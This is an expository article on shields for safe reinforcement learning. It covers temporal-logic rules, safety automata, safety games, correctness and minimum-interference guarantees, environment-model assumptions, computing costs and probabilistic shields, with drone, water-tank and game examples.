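# Shields and symbolic rule enforcement over learned policies: what they guarantee and where the guarantee ends

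## What is a shield, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces any action by a learning agent that could break a formally stated rule. The agent is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This training does not guarantee that the agent will follow any particular rule, either while it is learning or afterwards. Shields are one attempt to provide that guarantee from outside the agent, without changing how it learns.

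### Learning by trial and error

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its example. The drone flies over a six-by-six grid, where buildings fill some of the cells. Its *state* is the cell it is in. At each step it takes one of four *actions* (north, east, south, west) and receives a new state and a number, the *reward*. The reward is positive for reaching the address, negative for a crash, and slightly negative for every step, to discourage delay.

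A *policy* is the learned rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. For a map this small, a table with 36 rows is enough to store it; larger problems use a neural network instead. At first the policy is useless, so the agent must *explore*, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. As it gains experience, it can *exploit* more, which means taking the actions that have brought the most reward so far.

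Wind makes the outcome of an action uncertain. A drone that flies north from cell 4A reaches 4B with probability *p*; otherwise, the wind carries it into 5B, where there is a building. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of such a situation. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. The agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it uses the observed results of its actions to try to find the policy with the highest expected *return*. The return is the sum of all rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

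### Why reward does not keep the agent safe

During training, an agent that starts with no knowledge of buildings learns to avoid them by flying into them. This is harmless in a simulator but dangerous with a real drone over a street.

Training with a crash penalty does not remove the problem, because the agent maximises total reward and the penalty is only one term in it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a delivery, −1 for a crash and −0.01 for each step, and a safe detour takes ten steps more than a narrow gap between two buildings. The detour lowers the total reward by 0.1, while crashing instead of delivering lowers it by 2. Without discounting, the gap therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the risk of crashing in it is below 5%. If the designer raises the crash penalty to 10, the gap is still better at any risk below about 0.9%. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite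 penalty brings it to zero. Könighofer and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation where each cell had its own wind direction and a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The agent without a shield learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, despite a fairly high risk of hitting a building, because the reward function favoured it.

One option is to make the penalty for breaking a rule enormous. This can work for a single choice between permitted and forbidden options if the other values at stake have a known upper bound. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on neural networks that learn to care, derives the penalty needed in that case and shows that no fixed penalty is enough if those values can grow without limit. In practice, very large penalties also distort learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues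 trained a simulated robot to visit coloured regions of a nine-by-nine grid in a fixed order without crashing. With a large penalty and no shield, the robot still broke the rules during training and never reached the score that the same learner reached with an ordinary penalty.

The same researchers trained a simulated car to drive around a block, using a neural network as the policy. The car's rewards rose throughout training, but it was still hitting walls at the end. Longer training might have fixed this. However, a long run of flights or drives without a crash is evidence about the policy's average behaviour, and someone who needs to know that something will *never* happen needs a different kind of argument.

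### Three families of safe reinforcement learning

Könighofer and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. Methods in the first family shape the reward, with penalties for risky actions or bonuses for cautious ones, so they have the difficulty just described. Methods in the second family represent safety with a separate cost function, and the learner maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost. The designer then doesn't have to decide how many deliveries a crash is worth. But the limit applies to an average, so a drone that crashes on one flight in a thousand may still meet it.

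Shields belong to the third family of methods, which block unsafe actions at run time, whatever the policy proposes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes shields as a layer on top of any standard learning algorithm. In theory the layer allows no violations, but it often needs a description of how the environment behaves, a set of states already known to be safe, or an outside supervisor, which the other two families don't need.

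Alechina and Logan's lecture course, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, follows a different classification, in which "provably safe" methods form one class, divided by what they do with a bad action. A method may replace the action with a safe one, project it onto the nearest safe one (useful when an action is a quantity such as a steering angle), or mask it so the agent can't choose it. Methods from different families can also be combined, as when a shield blocks an action and penalizes the learner for proposing it.

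### Stating the rule

A shield can enforce only rules that somebody has written down exactly. Most of these rules are *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property is evident after finitely many steps. If a drone's flight breaks such a rule, it does so at a specific moment, and nothing the drone does later can undo the violation. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property. So is "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", because a drone that hasn't arrived by then has already broken the rule.

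Researchers usually write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A formula is true or false of a *trace*, the whole sequence of states and actions.

- **X** ("next"): X *g* is true if *g* holds one step from now.
- **G** ("always", from "globally"): G *g* is true if *g* holds now and at every later step.
- **F** ("eventually", from "finally"): F *g* is true if *g* holds now or at some later step.

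The operators can be combined. G(*r* or X *g*) requires that at every step, either *r* holds or *g* holds at the next step. For the drone, "never crash" is G(not *crash*), and "deliver at some point" is F *delivered*. The second formula is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of flight proves a violation. However long the drone has been circling, it might still deliver. Alechina and Logan therefore define the safety part of the logic without F. Its formulas use only "and", "or", X and G, and apply "not" only to basic statements. Rules of the "eventually" kind, which logicians call liveness properties, come up again in a later section.

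Every formula in this safety part has a *safety automaton*, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one step at a time and enters an error state when the trace breaks the rule. The automaton consists of a set of states, a starting state, a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of observation and action, and a set of safe states. A trace satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton visits only safe states.

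The grid robot of Alshiekh and colleagues had two rules. The first, against crashing, needs a machine with just two states, "fine" and "error", because the robot's position and next move determine whether it will crash. The second forbids staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, so its machine has to count those steps. In the logic, this rule can be written as G((*bomb* and *stay*) → (X not *stay* or XX not *stay*)), which means that whenever the robot stays on a bomb, it must move in one of the next two steps.

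| Machine's state | Robot stays on the bomb | Robot does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no stay yet | go to 1 | remain in 0 |
| 1: one stay | go to 2 | return to 0 |
| 2: two stays | go to error | return to 0 |
| Error | remain in error | remain in error |

Whether the robot may stay for another step depends on what it did before as well as its current position, and the automaton's state records exactly the part of the past that matters. Alechina and Logan point out that most provably safe methods evaluate an action using only the current state, so they cannot enforce a rule like this one unless someone first adds a counter to the state.

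An automaton by itself detects violations but doesn't prevent them. For the bomb rule, the shield only has to look one step ahead and forbid staying when the automaton is in state 2. Alshiekh and colleagues give a harder case, in which a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, when an automaton for "never go over the cliff" would not yet have detected anything wrong. To forbid the right actions early enough, the shield also needs an *environment model*, an abstract description of how the world may respond to each action. An algorithm uses the automaton and the environment model to work out which actions are still safe by solving a kind of two-player game, which the next section describes.

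### Before the choice or after it

There are two places to put a shield. A *pre-shield* acts before the agent chooses. At each step it hands the agent a list of the allowed actions, and the agent picks whichever of them its policy rates best. A *post-shield* comes after the choice. It lets a safe action through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. (Alshiekh and colleagues call the two "preemptive" and "post-posed".)

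If there is a building immediately east of the drone, a pre-shield limits the drone's choices to north, south and west. A post-shield checks the action the drone has chosen and, if it is east, replaces it with another before it reaches the motors.

A pre-shield leaves the decision with the learner, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that can. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that wraps the training environment and passes the list to the learner at every step as a row of yes-or-no values, one per action. A post-shield requires less, since it works even with a finished policy that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the post-shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

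Either way, the shield normally stays on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues say a post-shield should stay on because unsafe actions may remain in the final policy even if the learner is punished each time the shield corrects it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* raises the possibility of gradually lifting the shield as the agent's own policy becomes safe. That could save computation, but removing the shield also removes its guarantee, leaving only the learner's track record as evidence of safety.

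### From factory control to learning agents

Control engineers had the central idea thirty years before anyone applied it to reinforcement learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that move from one discrete event to the next, such as machines in a factory. They divided the events into controllable ones, which an outside "supervisor" can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. The supervisor tracks the events so far and disables some of the controllable ones to keep the system within a specification. Disabling all of them would often meet the specification but make the system useless, so Ramadge and Wonham looked for the "maximally permissive" supervisor, which forbids as little as possible. They showed that a single largest set of permitted behaviours always exists and that an algorithm can find it.

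Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that an anonymous reviewer of an early paper on supervisory control declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and that the third journal to consider the paper published it. They also describe how early users ran into rapid growth in the number of states. Ten machines with five states each make a combined system of about ten million states, and every further machine multiplies the number by five. Shields face the same growth. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

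The word "shield" comes from hardware design. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, started from the fact that many circuits are too complex for anyone to prove correct. They proposed to leave the circuit alone and attach a small second one that corrects its outputs. Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The full controller may weigh sensor readings, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but only a handful of rules are critical, among them that the two roads never have green together and that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield for these two rules fits in two lines:

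- The highway gets green only if the controller set it to green and no emergency vehicle is coming.
- The farm road gets green only if the controller set it to green, no emergency vehicle is coming, and the controller did not also set the highway to green.

A shield lets permitted outputs through unchanged and replaces forbidden ones with permitted ones. Bloem and colleagues call the two requirements *correctness* (the combined system always keeps the rules) and *minimum interference* (the shield changes an output only if it must, and then as little as possible). Minimum interference matters because the controller presumably does many useful things that the rules don't mention. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program at the first violation or hold back its outputs until they proved harmless. Neither method suits a traffic light, which has to show some colour at every moment, so its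 shield must correct a forbidden output immediately, without knowing what comes next.

The size of a shield depends on the rules and hardly at all on the controller. This made the idea attractive for machine learning, where the controller is a neural network that nobody can read. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to machine learning in a paper that first circulated in 2017 and appeared at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in 2018. They had to add a model of the environment, because a drone that flies north may end up north-east. The traffic-light shield did not need such a model, since a light turns red when the shield sets it to red. Könighofer and colleagues credit Fulton and Platzer with independently developing a related scheme for continuous systems, in which a theorem prover does the checking.

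### The bargain

Alshiekh and colleagues present their method as a way to combine the guarantees of a symbolic program with the performance of a learned policy. In their example of a self-driving car, people can state some rules in advance, such as keeping to the lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit, and a symbolic program can enforce them. It is harder to write down how to get somewhere quickly while driving as smoothly as a particular passenger likes, but a learner can pick this up from experience.

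Könighofer and colleagues tested this division of labour by adding a second drone to the delivery world. They built the shield on the assumption that the other drone was trying to cause a collision. With the shield, the learner never collided and learned an efficient route in a fraction of the training time. Without it, the learner collided many times before reaching a similar expected reward. The shield had taken over the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

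The grid-world results of Alshiekh and colleagues are encouraging, but their shield had an exact description of the environment, which nobody has for a city street. A shield's guarantee is relative to that description, so if the description marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Even a shield that keeps the agent out of every state labelled "collision" cannot ensure that a camera system applies the label correctly. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an environment model the main downside of their approach, but they argue that it is unavoidable because, if the allowed actions depend on the state of the world, something has to specify which actions are dangerous in which states.

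## How is a shield computed, and what exactly does it guarantee?

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the whole shield before the agent takes its first action. They describe the rule and the environment as two automata and combine these into a game between the agent and the environment. An algorithm works backwards from the states in which the agent has broken the rule and finds every earlier state from which the agent might be unable to avoid breaking it. The shield then keeps the agent out of all these states.

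### Two automata for a water tank

The worked example in their paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, an agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, which the agent can't control. A heater keeps the water warm. Its energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand, so the agent has to learn which levels use less energy.

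The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. In temporal logic, the limits on the level are G(*level* > 0) and G(*level* < 100). The rule about closing the valve is G((*open* and X *close*) → (XX *close* and XXX *close*)), and a matching formula covers opening it.

The *rule automaton* is the safety automaton for these formulas. It has to record the valve's setting and whether that setting has lasted one second, two seconds, or at least three. It enters its error state if the valve changes too early or the level leaves the permitted range.

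The *environment automaton* reads the same observations and actions but describes what the tank can do. In one second, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. If the level rose by 5 litres in a second, this automaton would enter its own error state, which would mean the environment model was wrong.

The environment automaton specifies what can happen, without probabilities. It is valid as long as nothing the real tank does sends it into its error state, so it may include events that never occur but must include every event that does. A designer who is unsure whether the inflow peaks at 1.8 or 2 litres per second can safely use 2. The automaton can also omit most details of the environment, so it can be finite even when the real environment has infinitely many states. The tank's shield, for example, needs the water level but not the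 water's temperature.

### The safety game

The next step is to run the two automata side by side. Each state of the combined machine pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the environment automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this machine as a two-player game. In each turn, the environment chooses what the agent observes, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the rule automaton ever enters its error state, and wins otherwise. A game of this kind is called a *safety game*.

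The environment player represents everything outside the agent's control. Treating it as an opponent means assuming that any event the environment automaton allows may happen at the worst possible moment. This is cautious for a water tank, where nobody is trying to cause a flood. The next section describes shields that use probabilities instead.

The tank's game has 602 states, which fits six valve situations (open or closed, for one, two or at least three seconds) multiplied by 100 water levels, plus two special states. One special state represents every violation of the rule. The other is a "paradise state", which the game enters if the environment automaton fails.

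### Working backwards

Könighofer and colleagues describe the algorithm that solves such a game. It starts with a set of dangerous states, those where the agent has already broken the rule. It then adds every state where the environment can answer each of the agent's possible actions with a move into the set, and repeats this step until no more can be added. The states outside the set form the *winning region*, from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the modelled environment does.

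For the tank, we can do this by hand, counting in whole litres. Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds and the level is 1. The valve has to stay closed for another second, during which a litre may flow out and leave the tank dry. The agent can't prevent this, so the state is dangerous. The state in which the valve has been closed for one second and the level is 2 is also dangerous, because a second later the tank may be in the first state.

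Now suppose the valve has been open for a while and the level is 3. Closing it is unsafe, because after one second the level may be 2 and the valve must stay closed for two more seconds. But the agent can leave the valve open, and then at least 1 litre flows in for every litre that flows out. The state is therefore safe even though one of its two actions is unsafe.

The same reasoning at the top of the tank completes the list:

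| Valve setting | Time in this setting | Dangerous levels |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 second | 1 and 2 |
| Closed | 2 seconds | 1 |
| Open | 1 second | 96 to 99 |
| Open | 2 seconds | 98 and 99 |

In each of these nine cases the level is still within its limits, but the agent may be unable to keep it there. All other states with a permitted level belong to the winning region.

### Reading off the shield

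The winning region determines the shield. A pre-shield allows an action if every outcome that the environment automaton permits lies in the winning region. A post-shield applies the same test to the action the agent chooses.

This gives the tank's shield its two main limits. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres if nothing flows out. From level 93 the tank reaches at most 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above level 93. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, which can lower the level by 3 × 1 = 3 litres. From level 4 the tank falls to 1 at worst, but from 3 it could run dry, so the shield forbids closing the valve below level 4.

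The complete shield is short enough to write down:

| Valve's present setting | Level | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 1 to 3 | stay open |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 4 to 97 | either |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 98 or 99 | close |
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 1 | open |
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 2 to 93 | either |
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 94 to 99 | stay closed |
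| Changed less than 3 seconds ago | any | keep the setting |

The numbers 93 and 4 come from combining the limits on the level with the three-second rule, and neither appears in the rules themselves. A valve that could change every second would need much narrower margins. Across most of the tank the agent can take any action, which leaves it room to learn how to save energy.

### The correctness theorem

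Alshiekh and colleagues prove two theorems about shields built this way. The first is *correctness*: whatever the learner does, every trace that the learner, shield and environment produce together satisfies the rule, and the shield always leaves at least one action available.

The run starts in the winning region. For any state in the region and any observation, at least one action is certain to keep the game there, because otherwise the algorithm would have marked the state as dangerous. The shield allows only such actions, so the game never leaves the region. The region contains no state in which the agent has broken the rule, unless the environment automaton has already failed. If the environment automaton is valid, it never fails, so the agent never breaks the rule.

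This argument doesn't depend on the learner. The theorem holds whether the learner is a finished policy, an untrained network that acts at random, or a program written to cause a flood, so the guarantee covers training as well as later use.

The theorem requires the run to start in the winning region, which is sometimes empty. If up to 3 litres per second could flow out of the tank while only 1 was certain to flow in, no way of operating the valve would reliably keep the tank from running dry. The algorithm would then mark every state as dangerous, and the designer would learn before the system was installed that no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is then to lower the safety requirements, if possible.

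The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete its task. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) tested shields on simulated robots that had to reach a target among obstacles. No robot hit an obstacle, but some got stuck before reaching the target.

### When the world departs from the environment model

The proof includes the word "unless" because Alshiekh and colleagues count a game state as safe if either the rule automaton is in a safe state or the environment automaton is in an error state. The agent therefore counts as having won if the world does something that the environment model rules out.

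The construction needs an environment model that limits which events can happen. Without those limits, the environment player could win by pouring 100 litres into the tank in one second, and no shield could exist for any useful rule. The theorem therefore covers only the events that the model allows.

The theorem guarantees nothing once the world departs from the environment model. Suppose a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres per second. The shield lets the agent open the valve at level 93, and over the next three seconds 9 litres flow in and the tank overflows. The shield does not respond to the fault. When the level rises by 3 litres in the first second, the environment automaton fails and the game enters the paradise state, where every action counts as winning. Taken literally, the construction then allows every action forever, even if the pipe recovers a second later.

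Researchers knew of this problem before anyone built shields for learning agents. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses programs that an algorithm generates from a specification of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". In one example, a flight control system must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the assumption is broken and the specification is satisfied whatever happens next, so the generated program may stop serving planes entirely. A better program would ignore the extra planes or respond a little more slowly.

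They also point out that a system can satisfy such a specification by *making* the assumptions fail. They compare this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets hurt, then injures one in the last few minutes.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues set four goals for a good system: it should be correct when the assumptions about its environment hold, do its best when they don't, keep trying when success is not certain, and help the environment meet the assumptions. The standard method of generating programs achieves only the first. Several other methods make the programs more robust. Some tolerate a limited number of broken assumptions if the environment then behaves normally for long enough. Others add transitions that let the program resume its duties after a disturbance, or aim to ensure that small departures from the assumptions cause only small failures. Bloem and colleagues find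 that each of these methods covers some cases and leaves others open.

The usual remedy for shields is a fallback, such as braking, landing, or taking the safest action available. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining one for any state outside the winning region. This is sensible, but the correctness theorem does not cover it. A fallback also helps only if the shield detects the problem. If the tank's sensor reports level 90 when the true level is 97, the environment automaton may detect nothing unusual, and the shield will let the agent open the valve.

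### The minimum-interference theorem

The second theorem, *minimum interference*, limits when the shield can block an action. There must be a possible world, consistent with the environment automaton and everything observed so far, in which taking the action would create a non-zero probability of breaking the rule later, whatever the learner did afterwards.

To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct such a world, in which every event that the environment automaton allows has a positive probability. The shield blocks an action only if the environment player could respond by forcing a violation. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation would come after finitely many steps. Each step has a positive probability in the constructed world, so the whole sequence does too. Allowing the action would therefore have created a risk of violation that no later decision could remove.

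Like correctness, the theorem holds only relative to the environment automaton. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, the valve could safely be opened at level 94, because the tank would reach 98.5 at most. The shield still blocks this, because the automaton allows an inflow of 2 litres per second. Including impossible events in the automaton therefore makes the shield needlessly strict, while leaving out possible ones makes it unsafe.

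Corsi, Mallik and colleagues state the result in terms of a maximally permissive controller, like the supervisor that Ramadge and Wonham looked for. Every enforceable safety rule has exactly one such controller, because safe controllers can be merged. If two controllers each keep the agent safe, then allowing whatever either allows is also safe, since each allowed action leads to a state that one of them can handle. A shield that intervenes as little as possible must therefore pass every action that the maximally permissive controller allows and replace any other action with an allowed one.

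This determines when a post-shield should intervene but not which replacement action it should choose. Alshiekh and colleagues use an arbitrary safe action if the agent has not suggested a safe one. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues pick the safe action closest to the original, but note that this may not be best in the long run and that how to choose a replacement is still an open problem.

Some shields give up minimum interference to simplify the construction. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. The simpler one computes a single safe controller and corrects the agent whenever its output differs in a relevant way from the controller's. This enforces the rule, but it also overrides safe actions that differ from the controller's output. The other design uses the whole winning region and interferes less.

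The method also handles rules about numbers, which ordinary temporal logic can't express directly. In one example, a system receives a number *x* at each step and answers with a number *y*. If *x* is below 10, the next *y* must be above 9, and if *x* is at least 10, the current *y* must not exceed *x*. When the inputs are 5 and then 10, and the system answers the second with 11, the shield changes that answer to 10, the only whole number that satisfies both requirements.

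### What it costs

Solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in it. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second and the shield for a nine-by-nine grid world in two seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

Shields are hard to compute because each additional feature that matters for safety multiplies the number of states in the game, a problem that early users of supervisory control also faced. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes this growth as exponential in the number of state variables. It proposes a separate shield for each agent, where each shield relies on guarantees from the others that must be established first.

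Complicated rules also make the game larger. Bloem and colleagues analysed hardware shields that must return control to the circuit within a fixed number of steps after a violation. Their upper bound on the number of game states is exponential in the combined size of the automata for the enforced rules.

The most effective way to keep the game small is to leave out everything irrelevant to safety. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers. A neural network learned to play from images of the screen. The shield had to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stop it from surfacing too early without divers. It needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers. The network never broke either rule, and its scores did not suffer. However, the shield read these values from the game's internal state, so it did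 not have to recognise anything on the screen.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. A full description of the game has about 10⁵⁰ states, largely because each dot may or may not have been eaten. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and leaving them out reduces the count to about 10¹² states. This was still too many to analyse at once, so the analysis looked only ten steps ahead and was split into many problems of about a million states each. The largest maze took about six hours on a single processor.

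A shield that looks only ten steps ahead guarantees the player a good chance of surviving those ten steps, but not that it can stay safe forever. In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded learner won 84% of its training games, compared with 4% for the learner without a shield. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither won any. Jansen and colleagues explain that, with three or four ghosts, a ten-step shield cannot stop the ghosts from surrounding the player before it finishes the game.

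Quantities such as position and speed cause a different problem, because they can take infinitely many values. A common solution is to divide the range of values into cells and treat each cell as one state. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues did this for a robot's position and heading, and counted a cell as unsafe if any part of it touched an obstacle. The resulting shield is safe, but it may block actions that a finer grid would show to be harmless, and the method may find no shield even where one exists. Shields take longer to compute on finer grids. In this study, increasing the number of cells about fourfold raised the computing time from 1 minute to 9 minutes 25 seconds.

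*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that also divides the state space into cells. Where an exact calculation would be too hard, it uses simulations to estimate which cells can be reached from which others. It stores the shield compactly as a decision tree. Simulation lets the tool handle more systems, but it can miss rare transitions, so the guarantee also depends on how well the simulations covered the system's behaviour.

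This computation has to be repeated if the rule changes, for example when a robot discovers a new obstacle. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues considered a robot that sees a square of 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Computing a shield for every arrangement in advance would require solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games. Instead, they computed one shield per cell and combined the relevant ones while the robot was moving.

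The algorithm keeps only the actions that all these shields allow, and it also removes the dead ends that can remain. For example, two shields may both allow a step into a gap where one then allows only a left turn and the other only a right turn. Updating the shield this way was up to five times faster than solving the whole game again, but an update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Each step of the simulated robot represented a tenth of a second, so many updates would come too late for a real robot moving at the same speed.

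Some shields are also slow to use. For a finite game, the shield can be a table, and checking an action means looking up one entry. Shields for rules about continuous quantities may have to solve a small logical problem at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured the slowdown in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using the best five of more than 250 navigation policies they trained. The shield made these policies 31 to 40 times slower, although it overrode only 5% to 11% of their actions.

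A verification program, which searches for inputs that make a neural network misbehave, found collisions for all five policies, even though none had collided in 100 random trials. Corsi, Amir and colleagues therefore kept the shield, but ran it only outside the regions of the input space where verification had proved the policy safe.

### Tempest

Until recently, using a shield also required a lot of specialised programming. *Tempest*, a program from Graz University of Technology, computes shields for environments with random outcomes. It ran from the command line and produced a table that researchers, most of whom work in Python, had to connect to their own software by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) introduces TempestPy, a Python library that removes this step. The user supplies an environment model, a rule and the highest acceptable risk. The library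 computes the shield and attaches it to any training environment that follows Gymnasium, a widely used standard.

The update also extends what Tempest can guarantee by adding a reliable way to calculate risks in games that combine chance with an opponent, which earlier versions lacked. In a demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal while an opponent patrolled the area. With a shield that accepted no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent, whereas an agent without a shield kept getting caught throughout training.

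Someone still has to write the environment model, which the paper calls a formidable challenge. For MiniGridSafe, a family of small grid worlds, the software can generate the model automatically because the environment is itself a computer program. It works from the definition of the grid world, so the two are certain to match. For any other environment, the user must write the model in a specialised language, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into states of that model. An error in either can invalidate the guarantee. Tempest also still lists every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Its developers plan to replace the list with formulas that each describe many states at once, and to generate environment models automatically for robotics simulators.

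## What can be guaranteed when outcomes are a matter of chance?

If the environment model is right, the shields described so far ensure that the agent never breaks a rule. This works only if the agent has some way of acting without risk. If every action has a small chance of ending badly, the designer can only limit the probability of harm, and a shield can guarantee less about such a limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can enforce the limit on every policy and also leave unchanged every policy that already respects it.

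### When any action might go wrong

A worst-case shield treats likely and unlikely events alike. On the six-by-six map of Könighofer and colleagues, the wind can push a northbound drone one cell east. The shield has to allow for a push on every move, so it treats even cells three moves from a building as dangerous. A drone that flies north from such a cell hits the building within three moves only if the wind pushes it each time. If each push has a probability of 5%, this happens once in 8,000 attempts.

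Faulty equipment causes a more serious problem. Sensors and motors rarely fail, but they can fail at any moment. If the environment model includes these failures, the worst case is a sensor that fails at every step, and the winning region may then be empty. The solution is to specify how likely each failure is and keep the probability of harm low.

### Risk within a fixed number of steps

A *probabilistic shield* blocks an action if the risk of harm after it is too high. This risk depends on what the agent does later, so the shield uses the lowest risk the agent could still achieve. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the lowest achievable probability of reaching a harmful state within *h* steps after it is at most a threshold ε.

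A short dynamic program computes these probabilities. Let *x*ₕ(*s*) be the least achievable probability of harm within *h* steps from state *s*.

- If *s* is a harmful state, *x*ₕ(*s*) = 1 for every *h*.
- For any other state, *x*₀(*s*) = 0, because no steps remain in which harm could occur.
- For *h* ≥ 1, the risk of an action *a* is the average of *x*ₕ₋₁(*s*′) over the possible next states *s*′, weighted by their probabilities. *x*ₕ(*s*) is the lowest such risk among the available actions.

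In cell 4A, for example, the drone has a building to its east and another to its north-east. If the wind pushes the drone off course with probability 0.05, flying north has a one-step risk of 0.05 and flying east has a risk of 1. With a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of one step, the shield allows north and blocks east. For a horizon of two steps, the program adds the risk that remains after the drone safely reaches 4B. Computing time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

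The horizon is finite because even a tiny risk at each step makes harm nearly certain over a long enough time. An agent that faces an unavoidable 0.1% risk of harm at every step has a 63% chance of coming to harm within 1,000 steps. With no horizon, a shield for such an agent would be almost as strict as a worst-case shield. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned environment model accumulate as the horizon grows.

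Könighofer and colleagues tested probabilistic shields in the windy delivery world from the first section, looking 20 steps ahead and using thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With a threshold of 0, which allowed no risk, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it learned to fly between the buildings, keeping slightly further from the walls than the drone without a shield. At these two thresholds, it also learned faster and got more reward than with a threshold of 0 or no shield, although the crashes did not stop entirely.

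### A threshold relative to the safest action

A fixed risk threshold can leave the agent with no allowed action. Suppose an otherwise safe action has a 10% chance of leading to a state where even the safest action has a risk of 0.5. The first action's risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so a threshold of 0.05 allows it. But if the agent reaches that state, every action there exceeds the threshold. When no action meets the threshold, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows those whose risk is within a fixed margin of the safest action's.

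Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem by always comparing each action with the safest one. Their *delta-shield* has a parameter δ between 0 and 1. The shield allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with δ = 0, it blocks nothing.

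The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one permitted action. But the permitted risk rises with the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows a risk of 0.02 where the safest action has a risk of 0.01, and a risk of 0.6 where the safest has 0.3. If some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, as a worst-case shield would. An additive version, which allows a fixed amount of risk above the safest action's, avoids this second problem.

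Delta-shields often help in practice. Jansen and colleagues tried them in a simulated warehouse, where a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other forklifts. During training, the learner without a shield completed 16% of its runs. Shielding its decisions at the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%.

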